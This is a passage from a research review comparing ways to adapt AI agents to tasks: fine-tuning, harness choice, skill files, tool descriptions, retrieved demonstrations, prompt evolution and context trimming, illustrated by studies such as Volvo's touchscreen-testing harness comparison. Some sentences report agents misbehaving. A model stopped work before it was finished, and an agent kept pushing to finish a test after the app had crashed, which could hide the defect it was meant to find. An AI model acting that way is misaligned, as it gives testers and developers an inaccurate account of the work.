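The 12 successes overstate how often Jev could replace a trained model, because eight of them were against methods that hadn't trained on the paper's labels. Of the 38 test sets where the method had trained on those labels, Jev replaced it on four. The researchers also picked 15 of the 24 papers as likely hard cases, so the overall success rate doesn't show how often Jev would succeed on an ordinary workload. The results still show which tasks suit Jev, as it succeeded on five of the six test sets with only two possible answers and on none of the five with more than 300.

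The most common reason Jev fell short, on 18 of 34 test sets, was that a label's name did not convey a rule the annotators followed. In one collection of hateful posts, the annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promoted hate groups, even if the posts did not call for violence. Jev applied the label literally, to 85 posts, while the annotators applied it to 150. The commercial models had the same difficulty with "Unknown" in the terrorism database.

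Šuppa and Kopčan tested this explanation by writing such rules into Jev's questions, which raised scores by 2.5 points on average, so the unstated rules matter. But a fuller revision of the questions, guided by labelled examples, added 14.4 points. Written rules seem to capture only part of what can be learned from examples, perhaps because annotators can't state all their habits.

Fine-tuning needn't take many examples. With 500 labels for training and some more for validation, the researchers used LoRA to fine-tune an open model with 27 billion parameters. In 13 comparisons, this closed a median of 97% of the gap between Jev and the papers' methods. The labels also helped without fine-tuning. Using them to revise Jev's questions and fit a simple statistical model to its answers closed 72% of the gap.

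The general models in these comparisons were not used as agents. None had tools, and most answered in a single call. An agent might have consulted the manual for coding terrorist incidents or searched for similar incidents that people had already labelled. Several of the commercial models were also cheaper versions rather than their makers' strongest.

### Code that the agent can run

The kernels for Amazon's Trainium chips, described earlier, also follow local rules that a general model can't guess. Some functions with plausible names don't exist, and data must come in blocks of particular shapes. But the compiler enforces these rules, so a model that can use the compiler can discover them.

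*NKI-Agent* gives the model two tools and up to ten turns. One tool compiles the kernel and returns any error messages. The other runs the kernel on random inputs and compares the results with those of a reference program. In a sample run, the task was to multiply two matrices:

1. The model called a function named `nl.matmul`. The compiler reported that no such function existed and gave the name of the right one.
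2. The model switched to that function but used blocks of the wrong shape. The compiler's error message stated which dimensions had to match.
3. The model rearranged the data. The kernel now compiled, but its results differed from the reference program's.
4. The model added a step that accumulates partial sums, and the kernel passed.

A single call would have ended at the first error. With these tools, Opus 4.8's success rate rose from 0% to 63.3% on the 60 tasks reported earlier, compared with 25.0% for the fine-tuned model. On a larger set of 150 tasks, it rose from 6.0% to 77.3%. The table shows each arrangement's success rate on the larger set, which has 50 tasks at each difficulty level.

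| Model | Mode | Single operations | Combined operations | Full components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Single call | 10% | 8% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | With tools | 84% | 74% | 74% |
| Small model, fine-tuned | Single call | 50% | 8% | 0% |
| Small model, fine-tuned | With tools | 30% | 16% | 16% |
| Small model, not fine-tuned | Single call | 34% | 8% | 0% |
| Small model, not fine-tuned | With tools | 26% | 18% | 16% |

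Fine-tuning helped most on single operations in a single call, where the trained model solved half the tasks and Opus solved a tenth. When both versions of the small model had tools, the benefit of training almost disappeared: the trained version solved 31 tasks and the untrained version 30. On single operations, tools made the small models worse, because the models sometimes altered correct code after an unrelated compiler warning or used up their turns trying alternatives.

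Feedback therefore helps only a model that can use it well. Claude Sonnet 4, with the same tools, solved 15.0% of the 60 tasks, fewer than the fine-tuned model. Similarly, the fine-tuned model didn't improve over its five rounds without tools, even though the harness compiled each attempt and returned the error text. In those rounds, it lacked the comparison with the reference program and had half as many turns.

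Opus's prompt also helped, because it contained templates for kernels with two, three and four dimensions. The researchers call this prompt the main reason for the gains on hard tasks, so the tools alone don't explain those gains. Each figure comes from a single run, but the lead over the fine-tuned model, 116 tasks against 31, is far too large to be due to chance.

The agent's check was unusually good because it made the same comparison that decided whether a kernel passed the benchmark. A programmer converting an existing program can use the original as a similar reference. An agent classifying a terrorist incident would have no such reference. It could confirm that "Unknown" is a permitted label, but no tool would show whether the database's coders would have chosen it. Many tasks fall between these extremes, such as writing a database query, which can run without an error and still answer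 the wrong question.

### What training costs in breadth

Fine-tuning teaches a model whatever predicts the right answer in its training data, including clues that may be missing when people use it. In the Reddit study, 69.3% of the anxiety posts contained the word "anxiety" or a variant of it. Huynh and Pham deleted the names of all four conditions from the test posts and retested most of the models. The fine-tuned Qwen model lost 25.4 points of F1 on the anxiety posts, falling to 0.559. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 8.6 points and fell to 0.720, ahead of every trained model. An early-detection tool would be most useful for people who haven't yet named their condition, and the original test gives little evidence of how well it would work for them.

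Fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because two encoders trained on the same collection of posts lost only about 13 points each. Huynh and Pham suggest training the same model on posts with and without the condition names to show how much of the dependence comes from the training data. They didn't run Claude Sonnet 5 on the altered posts.

Visa's models had a similar weakness with merchants absent from the training data. The fine-tuned Llama's recall fell to 81.5% of its level on familiar merchants, and the production model's fell to 68.0%. The Llama model reads a merchant's name as text, which may help it with names it hasn't seen. When the researchers replaced the names with arbitrary identifiers in training and testing, the Llama model did consistently worse.

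Agents can also come to depend on the harness they were trained in. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub. Most openly available training data for such work consists of trajectories from one harness, OpenHands. The researchers took general models and versions of them fine-tuned on OpenHands trajectories, and ran both in three other harnesses. The simplest, mini-swe-agent, has about 100 lines of code and only lets the model run shell commands. The table gives the share of problems solved.

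| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, general | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius-30B, fine-tuned from it | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, general | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego-32B, fine-tuned from it | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |

The Nebius model lost 29 points when it moved from OpenHands to mini-swe-agent. SWE-Lego lost even more in OpenCode, for the simpler reason that it wrote its tool calls in a format OpenCode couldn't read. As a result, most of its trajectories contained no usable action. A small format converter might fix that.

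Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the losses, because the general models' scores vary less between harnesses. Those scores do vary by fewer points, but Qwen3-32B still fell from 29.0% to 8.0% without any fine-tuning. The researchers also took the fine-tuned models' OpenHands scores from published figures instead of running those tests themselves, which may account for some of the difference. Although the fine-tuned models lost much of what they had gained from training, both still scored higher than their general versions in every harness, except for SWE-Lego in OpenCode.

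*CoTrace* (2026) reports a case where training did make a model perform worse. On a related set of software problems, a model trained by imitation solved 24.7% in mini-swe-agent, compared with 34.7% before training. The trained model solved 35.0% in a harness developed alongside it. In mini-swe-agent, it had often stopped without submitting any change to the code, and switching to the matching harness cut these cases from 155 to 64.

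The training method may affect how well a model works in an unfamiliar harness. In *CoTrace*, a version trained by reinforcement learning solved 36.7% of tasks in mini-swe-agent, slightly more than the untrained model. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) found a larger difference in an unfamiliar harness, where a model trained by imitation produced a valid submission on only 17.7% of tasks and one trained by reinforcement learning did so on 83.9%. Imitation may teach a model the exact sequence of commands that suits one harness, while reinforcement learning requires it to learn what gets results. But the reinforcement learning in that study also took place in a single harness, so this explanation is uncertain.

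A new harness can also help a trained model. *Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trained an assistant for email, calendars and similar office work. In a stronger harness, the share of tasks on which all three of its attempts succeeded rose from 31.7% to 41.0%.

General models usually tolerate a change of harness better than fine-tuned ones. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven general models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-swe-agent. On the 45 hardest software problems, changing the harness altered the outcome of about as many tasks as running the same harness again. But OpenCode lowered one model's score by 8 to 9 points on a larger set of problems and raised another's by 14 points on the hardest ones. A team that changes its harness should therefore retest even a general model, but a fine-tuned one may also need new training data.

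## How can an agent be adapted to a task without training?

A general model starts without the task-specific knowledge that fine-tuning supplies, such as how to heat a mug in ALFWorld or which columns a database query should return. A developer can add that knowledge to the agent's context or tools without changing the weights, using written instructions, better tool descriptions, recorded solutions or notes from earlier attempts. With the right material, a cheap model can perform nearly as well as a much more expensive one. But the gains shrink when the material fits the task less well, and most of these methods, like fine-tuning, need examples or rewards from the task.

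### Written instructions and skill files

Instructions in the prompt take up context on every task, even when they are irrelevant. Skill files avoid this. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as a folder containing a file of written instructions and, optionally, scripts, templates and reference documents. The harness shows the agent which skills exist, and the agent opens one when the task seems to call for it.

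Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks from eight fields, with and without human-written skills. The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. Success rates rose by 28.8 points on natural science tasks but only 11.6 on software engineering tasks, perhaps because general training already covers software well.

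Skills will probably help less on ordinary work, because Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and the remaining skills fit their tasks unusually well. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, give the example of a task that involves finding flood days at water-monitoring stations. One skill explains how to download the water levels, another gives the web address of the flood thresholds, and a third contains code for counting flood days. Li and colleagues had screened out skills that gave away answers, but these three still lay out nearly the whole method.

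Liu and colleagues then made the conditions more realistic, using 84 of the tasks and 34,198 skills from public repositories. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Skills available | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Skills written for the task, with an order to load them all | 55.4% |
| The same skills, loaded if the agent chooses | 51.2% |
| The same skills mixed with others | 43.5% |
| Whatever the agent finds in the full collection, including those skills | 40.1% |
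| Whatever it finds once those skills are removed | 38.4% |
| None | 35.4% |

With only general-purpose skills to search, Opus gained 3 points, and two weaker models did slightly worse than with no skills. Poor search is only part of the problem. Even when the relevant skills were directly available, Opus loaded all of them in only 49% of attempts. Letting the agent rewrite the skills it found to suit the task recovered much of the loss, if the collection contained relevant skills.

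Agents have had less success writing skills from scratch. In SkillsBench, three combinations wrote their own skills before attempting each task, and their success rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than without skills. Some agents never opened the skills they had written, and others followed instructions that were wrong but stated with confidence. On finance tasks, *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) found an average score of 0.366 without skills, 0.371 with self-written skills and 0.528 with curated ones. Curated skills helped most where they contained tested programs. They raised scores from 0.307 to 0.585 on portfolio construction, but only from 0.458 to 0.512 on company analysis. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from working code rather than advice.

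A skill that an agent writes for itself might work better if the agent kept and corrected it over many tasks. *FinSkillBench* (2026) raises this possibility but didn't test it. Its agents had to write a skill, reload it and solve the task within 12 turns.

### Does the wording of a skill matter?

Developers often shorten skills to save money. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged*, used 40 SkillsBench tasks to test whether this works. They ran each of ten arrangements three times per task, for 1,200 runs in total. The table shows seven of the ten.

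| Agent's model | Skill | Length in tokens | Success rate | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | None | 0 | 26.7% | $0.0078 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Original | 4,550 | 42.5% | $0.0062 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Cut by a program, original sentences kept | 3,566 | 44.2% | $0.0066 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Rewritten by a model as plain text | 2,785 | 37.5% | $0.0066 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Rewritten by a model under headings | 2,981 | 29.2% | $0.0075 |
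| GPT-5.5 | Original | 4,550 | 64.2% | $0.0406 |
| GPT-5.5 | Rewritten by a model under headings | 2,981 | 55.8% | $0.0347 |

Shortening the skill saved no money on the small model. An agent processes its context again at every step, so a run used about 47,000 tokens, and the provider billed 95% of the input at a lower rate for repeated text. The skill is a small part of that discounted input. On GPT-5.5, the rewritten skill cost about 15% less per task than the original, but the success rate was 8.4 percentage points lower.

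Changing the agent's model had the largest effect. With the original skill, GPT-5.5's success rate was 21.7 points higher than GPT-5.4-mini's, at about 6.5 times the cost. Rewriting the skill under headings lowered GPT-5.4-mini's success rate by 13.3 points, but this drop was not statistically significant after Xu and Wu corrected for multiple comparisons. The 26.7-point gain from running the rewritten skill on GPT-5.5 instead remained significant. Giving GPT-5.4-mini a skill still raised its success rate by 15.8 points at no extra cost.

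### Tool descriptions

An agent relies largely on tools' descriptions to decide which tool to call and what inputs to give it. Programmers often write these descriptions for other programmers, who can guess what is missing. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (Guo, Dong et al., 2026) describes a tool that looks up the year a scientific work was published. When a question concerned Newton's law of universal gravitation, the agent entered "Law of Universal Gravitation", which is not the title of any work. After the description was changed to require the full title, the agent entered *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica* and the call succeeded.

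The researchers tested GPT-4.1 as an agent on requests that needed several tools. It completed 33.5% of them with the original tool descriptions, 41.5% with descriptions improved by a prompted model, and 44.6% with descriptions from a model fine-tuned to write them. Most of the gain therefore needed no training. On requests that needed a single tool, the prompted model's descriptions did slightly better than the fine-tuned model's. All these rates are probably higher than an agent would achieve in use, because the test put the agent back on the correct path after every wrong call.

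Poor tool descriptions are common. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, examined 856 tools that use MCP, a standard way of connecting agents to outside software. They found at least one defect in 97.1% of the descriptions, and 56% didn't state the tool's purpose clearly. Fuller descriptions raised task success by a median of 5.85 percentage points.

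Anthropic advises developers to describe each tool in at least three or four sentences, including when not to use it and what information it doesn't return. For tools with complicated inputs, it suggests adding sample inputs, which fits Yang and colleagues' experience in 2023 that instructions without examples worked poorly.

### Retrieved demonstrations, step by step

A few fixed examples can't cover every situation an agent will meet. A harness can instead keep a large collection of recorded solutions and show the agent only those that resemble its current situation. Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Distillation*, used this to pass knowledge from a strong model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to a cheap one, GPT-4.1-mini. In ALFWorld, the method works as follows:

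1. Sonnet plays 500 training games. The system stores its plan for each game and, for every step, what it saw, its reasoning and its action.
2. An embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that similar texts get similar vectors, processes every stored goal, plan and piece of reasoning.
3. When a new game starts, the system finds the stored games with the most similar goals and puts their plans into GPT-4.1-mini's context. GPT-4.1-mini then writes its own plan.
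4. Before each action, the system finds the six most similar stored steps and adds them to the context, along with a few steps around each. GPT-4.1-mini then chooses its action.

To rank step *t* of stored game *i*, the system averages three similarities:

$$s_{i,t} = \frac{1}{3}\left[\cos(g, g_i) + \cos(p, p_i) + \cos(r, r_{i,t})\right]$$

Here *g*, *p* and *r* are the vectors for the current goal, plan and reasoning, and the terms with subscripts are their stored counterparts. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

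With the examples, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate on the 134 unfamiliar games rose from 0.18 to 0.87. Sonnet reached 0.89, succeeding in two or three more games, at more than twice the cost. The examples made each step longer but cut the average game from 27 steps to 12, because GPT-4.1-mini took fewer aimless steps. A hundred recorded games were enough to reach a success rate of 0.84. Showing whole games once at the start worked as well as choosing short extracts at each step, but cost about a quarter more.

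In a fuller version, GPT-4.1-mini proposes three actions at every step, and Sonnet takes over for that step if they differ. Sonnet handled only 3.9% of steps, and the success rate rose to 0.96. Sonnet reached 0.94 when it received the stored examples, so most of the improvement over its original score comes from the examples.

Sarukkai and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini for ALFWorld, and it scored 0.94. They compare this with the 0.96 scored by the fuller version, which includes help from Sonnet. Without that help, the score was 0.87, so fine-tuning produced the better cheap model.

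The method did less well on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated email, calendar, music and other apps. Examples raised GPT-4.1-mini's success rate from 0.28 to 0.55, still far below Sonnet's 0.83, though at 15% of the cost. Attempts to fine-tune for AppWorld failed. The commercial training service returned errors, and an open model solved no tasks after training. These failures are a practical argument against fine-tuning, but they don't show how well a successful attempt would have worked.

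A model acting as judge reviewed 53 AppWorld tasks that Sonnet solved and GPT-4.1-mini failed despite its examples. It attributed 33 of the failures to something the examples didn't show. In one of these 33 tasks, the agent had to remove songs from a music queue. Sonnet had removed them from the back so that the positions of the remaining songs didn't change. The examples retrieved for GPT-4.1-mini showed how to read a queue, but not how to delete from one. More varied recordings might therefore help more than additional recordings of the same operations.

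Recording the 500 games cost $29.50, which the savings from the fuller version cover after 843 new games. This calculation leaves out discounts for repeated text, which would probably favour Sonnet. Less of GPT-4.1-mini's text repeats exactly, because it receives different examples near the start of its context at every step, while Sonnet's context mostly grows at the end.

### Automatic prompt improvement

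A program can also search for better instructions by testing them. *RoboPhD* (Borthwick and Ash, 2026) did this for agents that turn questions into SQL database queries. Each agent consists of a set of written instructions and a script that describes the database. The first version had about 70 lines in total and only listed the database's tables and columns.

In each round, three versions of the agent answer the same questions, 30 from each of five databases. A coding agent then reads the errors and writes a new version that combines the best techniques so far. The new version meets the latest winner and another strong version in the next round. The system ranks versions by Elo rating, a method from chess. After each pairing, a version's rating changes by

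$$\Delta = 32\,(S - E)$$

where *S* is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and *E* is the result that the current ratings predict. A win over a stronger rival therefore counts for more.

After 18 rounds, the best version had a script of about 1,000 lines and 527 lines of instructions. It now gave less detail about large databases, which had previously overflowed the context. It also now followed the conventions of BIRD, the benchmark that supplied the questions. For example, an answer to "Which movie has the best rating?" must contain only the title, because BIRD counts an extra column as an error. The table shows accuracy on BIRD's development questions and the cost per question in cents.

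| Model | First version | Best evolved version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57.2% (0.34¢) | 66.1% (0.51¢) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.7% (0.56¢) | 69.2% (0.87¢) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.0% (1.61¢) | 71.3% (3.13¢) |

The evolved Haiku agent slightly outscored the unimproved Sonnet agent and cost 9% less. The saving is small because the longer prompt raised the cost of running Haiku by half. The evolved Sonnet agent matched the unimproved Opus agent at little more than half the cost. The weakest model gained the most, perhaps because stronger models already do much of what the instructions describe.

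The evolved Opus agent scored 73.67% on BIRD's separate test questions, up from 72.16%. This equals the published score of CSC-SQL, whose models were trained with reinforcement learning, but is lower than the scores of several systems that include fine-tuned parts. The best system on Borthwick and Ash's list scored 77.14% using the general model GPT-4o, data analysis and automatic extraction of metadata (information about what a database contains).

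### Learning from past attempts

An agent can also collect its own lessons while it works, as in StepLearn, the method Zhao and colleagues used in the ALFWorld experiment described earlier. After an informative step, such as an error or a change of page, a small second model may propose a lesson covering when it applies, what to do and what should happen as a result. In one online shop, the lesson was to click the account link when looking for customer information. The predicted effects were a new web address and progress on the task, and an error message would count against the lesson.

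The agent can use a new lesson from the next step onward, but only within the same attempt. Before later attempts can use it, the lesson has to predict correctly in attempts other than the one that produced it. If *n* attempts have given a clear verdict and *n*⁺ of them support the lesson, the system keeps it when

$$n^+ \geq 2 \quad \text{and} \quad n^+ \geq 0.67\,n$$

This is meant to stop one lucky or misread result from misleading the agent permanently. The system also withdraws accepted lessons that prove unhelpful. When Zhao and colleagues turned off these withdrawals, GPT-5-mini's average on ALFWorld fell from 84.0% to 76.4%.

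StepLearn's ALFWorld scores were already high before any game was replayed, so playing the same games five times explains little of them. In the first round, GPT-5-mini succeeded on 85.1% of games and Qwen3.5-35B on 86.6%, though lessons from earlier games in that round could help with later ones. Some of the gain may also come from the rest of the harness, such as the prompt's general advice on finding, transforming and placing objects.

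The table compares StepLearn with supervised fine-tuning (training on recorded examples), both applied to Qwen3.5-35B. It shows the ALFWorld results given earlier and results on WebArena-Lite, a set of browser tasks on sites such as a shop and a discussion forum.

| Method | ALFWorld success | WebArena-Lite success |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 66.4% | 25.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 58.5% | 32.9% |
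| StepLearn | 88.1% | 57.8% |

StepLearn clearly outperforms fine-tuning on both benchmarks, but the fine-tuned model on ALFWorld was a weak baseline. It was trained on the untrained model's own first attempts, including the failures, so it also learned to copy mistakes. Fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini reached 94% on ALFWorld in Sarukkai and colleagues' experiment, and several small models trained by reinforcement learning have exceeded 96%. The WebArena-Lite comparison is more informative because the fine-tuned model there learned from 9,415 outside examples.

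The published costs are harder to compare because they cover different things. Zhao and colleagues list $48.60 for StepLearn on ALFWorld and $31.10 on WebArena-Lite, against $24.40 and $59.60 for fine-tuning. The StepLearn figures are the cost of running GPT-5-mini through all five rounds, while the fine-tuning figures include the computing time to train Qwen but not the cost of running it afterwards. Running GPT-5-mini without learning cost $43.60 and $23.80, so StepLearn added only about $5 and $7. That is less than the cost of training Qwen on either benchmark, although the comparison is still between different models.

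### Changing the environment

Some of an agent's mistakes are easier to prevent in the tools than in the model. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, studied 142 failed attempts at airline bookings, shop returns, file management, medical records and customer-service data. Agents often had the right information and then made a simple error, such as miscalculating an average. When the researchers gave the model only the relevant numbers, it consistently got such calculations right, so they blamed the clutter in its context. They left the agent and its prompts alone and changed the tools in three ways:

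- **Showing more of the situation.** The medical records tool now reports how many records exist and how many the agent has seen. The command for changing folders confirms the new location.
- **Doing routine reasoning in code.** The shop's tool also returns products sorted by price, and the airline's tool marks which reservations the rules allow a customer to change.
- **Combining likely steps.** A request for a customer's profile also returns the customer's orders, because agents almost always ask for these next.

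Averaged over three general models, success rates rose by 6.7 to 12.5 points, depending on the type of work. The gain was 11.8 points on tasks the researchers had studied and 7.0 points on tasks they had set aside. The 7.0-point gain is the better estimate for new work. API costs fell by 7% to 18% because agents needed fewer steps, except on medical tasks. Those cost about 30% more because agents no longer stopped before they had read all the records.

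The same changes helped xLAM-2 8B, which Salesforce had fine-tuned to use tools. Its success rate rose by 3.3 points on the studied tasks and 8.8 on the others. A developer can therefore improve the environment first and still fine-tune later. But these changes require control over the tools, and they help only with rules that someone can write as code, such as an airline's refund policy. They may not help an agent match the habits of people labelling hateful posts.

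### Task data without fine-tuning

Adapting an agent without changing its weights still requires task data. RoboPhD used about 6,600 questions with known correct answers. Sarukkai and colleagues needed hundreds of recorded solutions and a stronger model that could already do much of the work. StepLearn uses feedback from the environment, including whether an attempt succeeded, and a real website may not provide that feedback. Song and colleagues compared the agents' actions with the expected solutions on 30 tasks of each type. Anthropic recommends building a large set of realistic tasks even for testing tool descriptions.

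With these methods, a developer can add a missing example or correct a bad instruction immediately, and can often give the same material to another model. Sarukkai and colleagues, for example, used Sonnet's recordings with both GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.3-70B. But fine-tuning may work better with the same labels, as it did in Šuppa and Kopčan's tests with about 500 labels. A developer with enough examples to adapt an agent may therefore have enough to fine-tune a small model.

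## Should the software or the model decide the next step?

The agents described so far mostly run in a general loop, in which the model chooses every action. A developer can instead write the order of steps into the harness and leave the model only certain decisions, such as which button to press on the current screen. In such a fixed workflow, code determines when the system reads the screen, what it asks the model and which helper runs next. A team can get a general loop ready-made from a vendor, who also maintains it.

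Most harness comparisons test one general loop against another. Volvo Group, the Swedish vehicle maker, provided a rare comparison of a general loop with a fixed workflow already in daily use.

### Volvo's two kinds of test agent

Khoee, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Build or Adopt?*, studied agents that test the touchscreen system in Volvo's vehicles. A tester writes an instruction in ordinary language, for example to open the climate app and switch the floor air on and then off, and the agent carries it out on a test rig. Volvo built its own harness because no capable general one existed at the time. That harness repeats four steps:

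1. It takes a screenshot and reads the list of elements on the screen, keeping those that show text or that a person can operate.
2. It calls the model once. The model returns an updated checklist, a judgement of whether the test is finished, and the next action.
3. It checks that the chosen tool exists and that the inputs are valid.
4. It carries out the action and records the outcome in a log.

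The harness then builds the prompt from scratch, including the log and the screenshots from before and after the last action, but no earlier screenshots.

For comparison, the researchers used MCP to connect the same tools to two general harnesses, Claude Code (Anthropic's programming agent) and OpenCode (an open-source programming agent). Both received instructions, such as to look at the screen before acting and to check each action afterwards. Otherwise, the model decided when to look, which tool to call and when to stop. Its context kept every action and result until the harness condensed them.

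The researchers used 66 in-vehicle tasks from Volvo's test cases and 56 tasks in public phone apps, 40 in Google Maps and 16 in Booking.com. The Volvo tasks list the steps, while the public-app tasks give only a goal, such as finding a hotel for certain dates. Each arrangement attempted every Volvo task twice and every public-app task three times. GPT-5.6 Sol judged recordings of the runs. In a check on one round of Booking.com runs, its verdicts matched the researchers' on every run with a clear outcome.

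### Success and recovery

On the in-vehicle tasks, every setup succeeded in 55% to 61% of runs. With the same model, the general harnesses scored 0.8 to 4.5 points lower than Volvo's, but none of these differences was statistically significant. On Google Maps, the general harnesses scored higher with every model. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 53% of runs in Volvo's harness and 80% in OpenCode. With Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, the general harnesses led by 9 to 11 points. They also scored higher on Booking.com, but 16 tasks are too few to establish a difference.

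In the table, a task counts as inconsistent if repeated runs had different outcomes. Recovery is the share of runs that succeeded despite at least one wrong action.

| Model | Harness | In-vehicle: inconsistent tasks | In-vehicle: cost per task | Google Maps: recovery | Google Maps: cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Volvo's | 2% | $0.35 | 24% | $1.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenCode | 5% | $0.92 | 78% | $2.34 |
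| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Volvo's | 2% | $0.46 | 40% | $1.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OpenCode | 5% | $2.15 | 83% | $3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 9% | $4.97 | 83% | $5.01 |

The general harnesses did better than Volvo's on Google Maps even though they made more mistakes. About 88% of their actions were correct, against 93% to 98% in Volvo's harness, but they recovered from mistakes far more often. Khoee and colleagues attribute this to the general harnesses' longer history, which lets the model notice that an action had no effect. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by giving Volvo's harness a longer history. On the in-vehicle tasks, recovery was low in every harness, probably because a test that prescribes each step leaves no other route to the goal.

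Volvo had refined its harness for its own apps, and the public-app tests also used a different device and a different style of instructions. Any of these could explain the gap, so the results don't show that the harness is worse at unfamiliar apps in general.

Recovery can also be unwelcome in testing, because an agent that finds a way around a broken button may hide the defect it was meant to find. One of the five testers the researchers interviewed recalled that, after a model update, Volvo's agent kept trying to finish a test even though the app had crashed. Consistency matters too, because testers often check failures by hand. The general harnesses gave inconsistent results on 3 to 6 of the 66 in-vehicle tasks, compared with 1 or 2 for Volvo's. On Google Maps, the general harnesses were more consistent than Volvo's.

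### What Volvo would save

With the same model, the in-vehicle tests cost 2.6 to 10.7 times as much in the general harnesses as in Volvo's. Most of the extra tokens are history that the general harnesses resend at every step. The tests took no longer, because Volvo's harness photographs and reads the screen before every action, whether or not the model needs it.

Engineering costs less with a general harness. Volvo's four developers together spend about half of one full-time job on their own harness, and the researchers estimate that with a general one, the remaining work on tools and instructions would take a tenth of a job. If Volvo runs 60 tests every working night, the extra model cost equals the pay for 0.06 to 0.39 of a full-time job, which is less than the 0.4 saved. Total monthly cost would therefore fall by between 3% with Claude Code and 66% with OpenCode.

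The 3% saving would be easy to lose. Model costs rise with the number of tests while the engineering saving stays the same, so Claude Code would lose its advantage at about 62 tests a night. The cheapest OpenCode arrangement would keep its advantage up to about 400 tests a night. The engineering figures are estimates, and Volvo had not yet released the general version to its testers. The calculation leaves out the time testers would spend on extra inconsistent results.

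In interviews, developers explained why the custom harness takes so much work. One said even adding a second way to tap a screen element means testing everything again, since the extra choice might change how the agent behaves elsewhere. A request to operate several devices in one test conflicted with assumptions in the loop. The developers who had used both kinds found the general harness easier to build and extend, although three of them also co-wrote the study. But they missed having control over what the model sees, and a vendor's update can now change the agent's behaviour even when Volvo changes nothing.

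Volvo's harness still works as well as the alternatives on the tests it was built for, but maintaining it became harder to justify once vendors offered something similar. Khoee and colleagues call this "ecosystem-induced technical debt". They recommend the general harness for workloads like Volvo's, and a custom one mainly where consistency or control over the context matters more than reducing maintenance.

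### Letting the context grow, and trimming it

Volvo's harness keeps costs down by rebuilding the context at each step. General harnesses usually let the history grow and shorten it when it gets too long. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a harness in which they could change one part at a time. They tested it with four models on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Their fullest method of trimming works as follows:

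1. The system prompt, the task and the most recent steps always stay word for word.
2. When the history fills 60% of the available context, the harness replaces bulky older tool results with short placeholders and stores the originals elsewhere.
3. If the history still fills 85%, the harness has the model summarise the oldest steps in a separate call.

They compared this combination with placeholders alone, summaries alone and no trimming. Trimming raised success on SWE-bench Verified by an average of 35.7 points with a limit of 32,000 tokens, but by only 2.7 points with a limit of 128,000. Without trimming, 78.7% of runs ended because they overflowed the smaller limit, while 8.7% overflowed the larger one. Trimming therefore helps mainly by letting runs continue. The three trimming methods had similar success rates, but the combination was usually cheapest, because placeholders cost almost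 nothing and often make a summary unnecessary.

Trimming can also discard something the agent needs later. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that it is hard to know which tokens future steps will require. Anthropic's hosted agents therefore keep a full log outside the context, and the harness can fetch any part of it. Fan and colleagues tested a similar idea by giving the model a tool for retrieving the removed results. In more than half of the settings with this tool, no model called it, and retrieval didn't improve success over placeholders alone. Anthropic gives no success rates for its log, but the log also lets a new harness resume after a crash.

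Trimming too early does more obvious harm. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven harnesses on 300 office and programming tasks. In 38 of 237 inspected runs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in a harness called Nanobot, a trimming notice replaced some tool results before the model had seen them. In one of these runs, the model repeatedly read the same source files in small pieces and wrote no code until the 46th request.

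An engineer at Anthropic describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to wrap up work before it was finished as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Summarising the history didn't solve this, so the harness cleared the context completely and started a fresh agent with a written handover of the current state and next steps. These resets worked, but they added delay, token use and complexity.

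When Anthropic moved the harness to Claude Opus 4.5, the model no longer stopped early, so the engineer removed the resets. Each part of a harness is based on an assumption about what the model can't do, and a new model can make that assumption false. Fixed workflows contain many such assumptions, which is one reason Volvo's developers had to revisit their workflows with each model. Vendors of general harnesses face the same problem, but a vendor's fix serves all its customers.

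### One shell or many tools

Shell commands can read, edit and search files and run programs, so an agent for computer work may need no other tool. Most commercial harnesses also offer separate tools for these jobs, each with named inputs. Fan and colleagues compared a shell alone with a set of seven extra tools for files, searching and web pages. The table gives success rates, with the cost per task in brackets. It includes three sizes of Nemotron-3, a family of open models from Nvidia.

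| Model | SWE-bench Verified, all tools | SWE-bench Verified, shell only | Terminal-Bench, all tools | Terminal-Bench, shell only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
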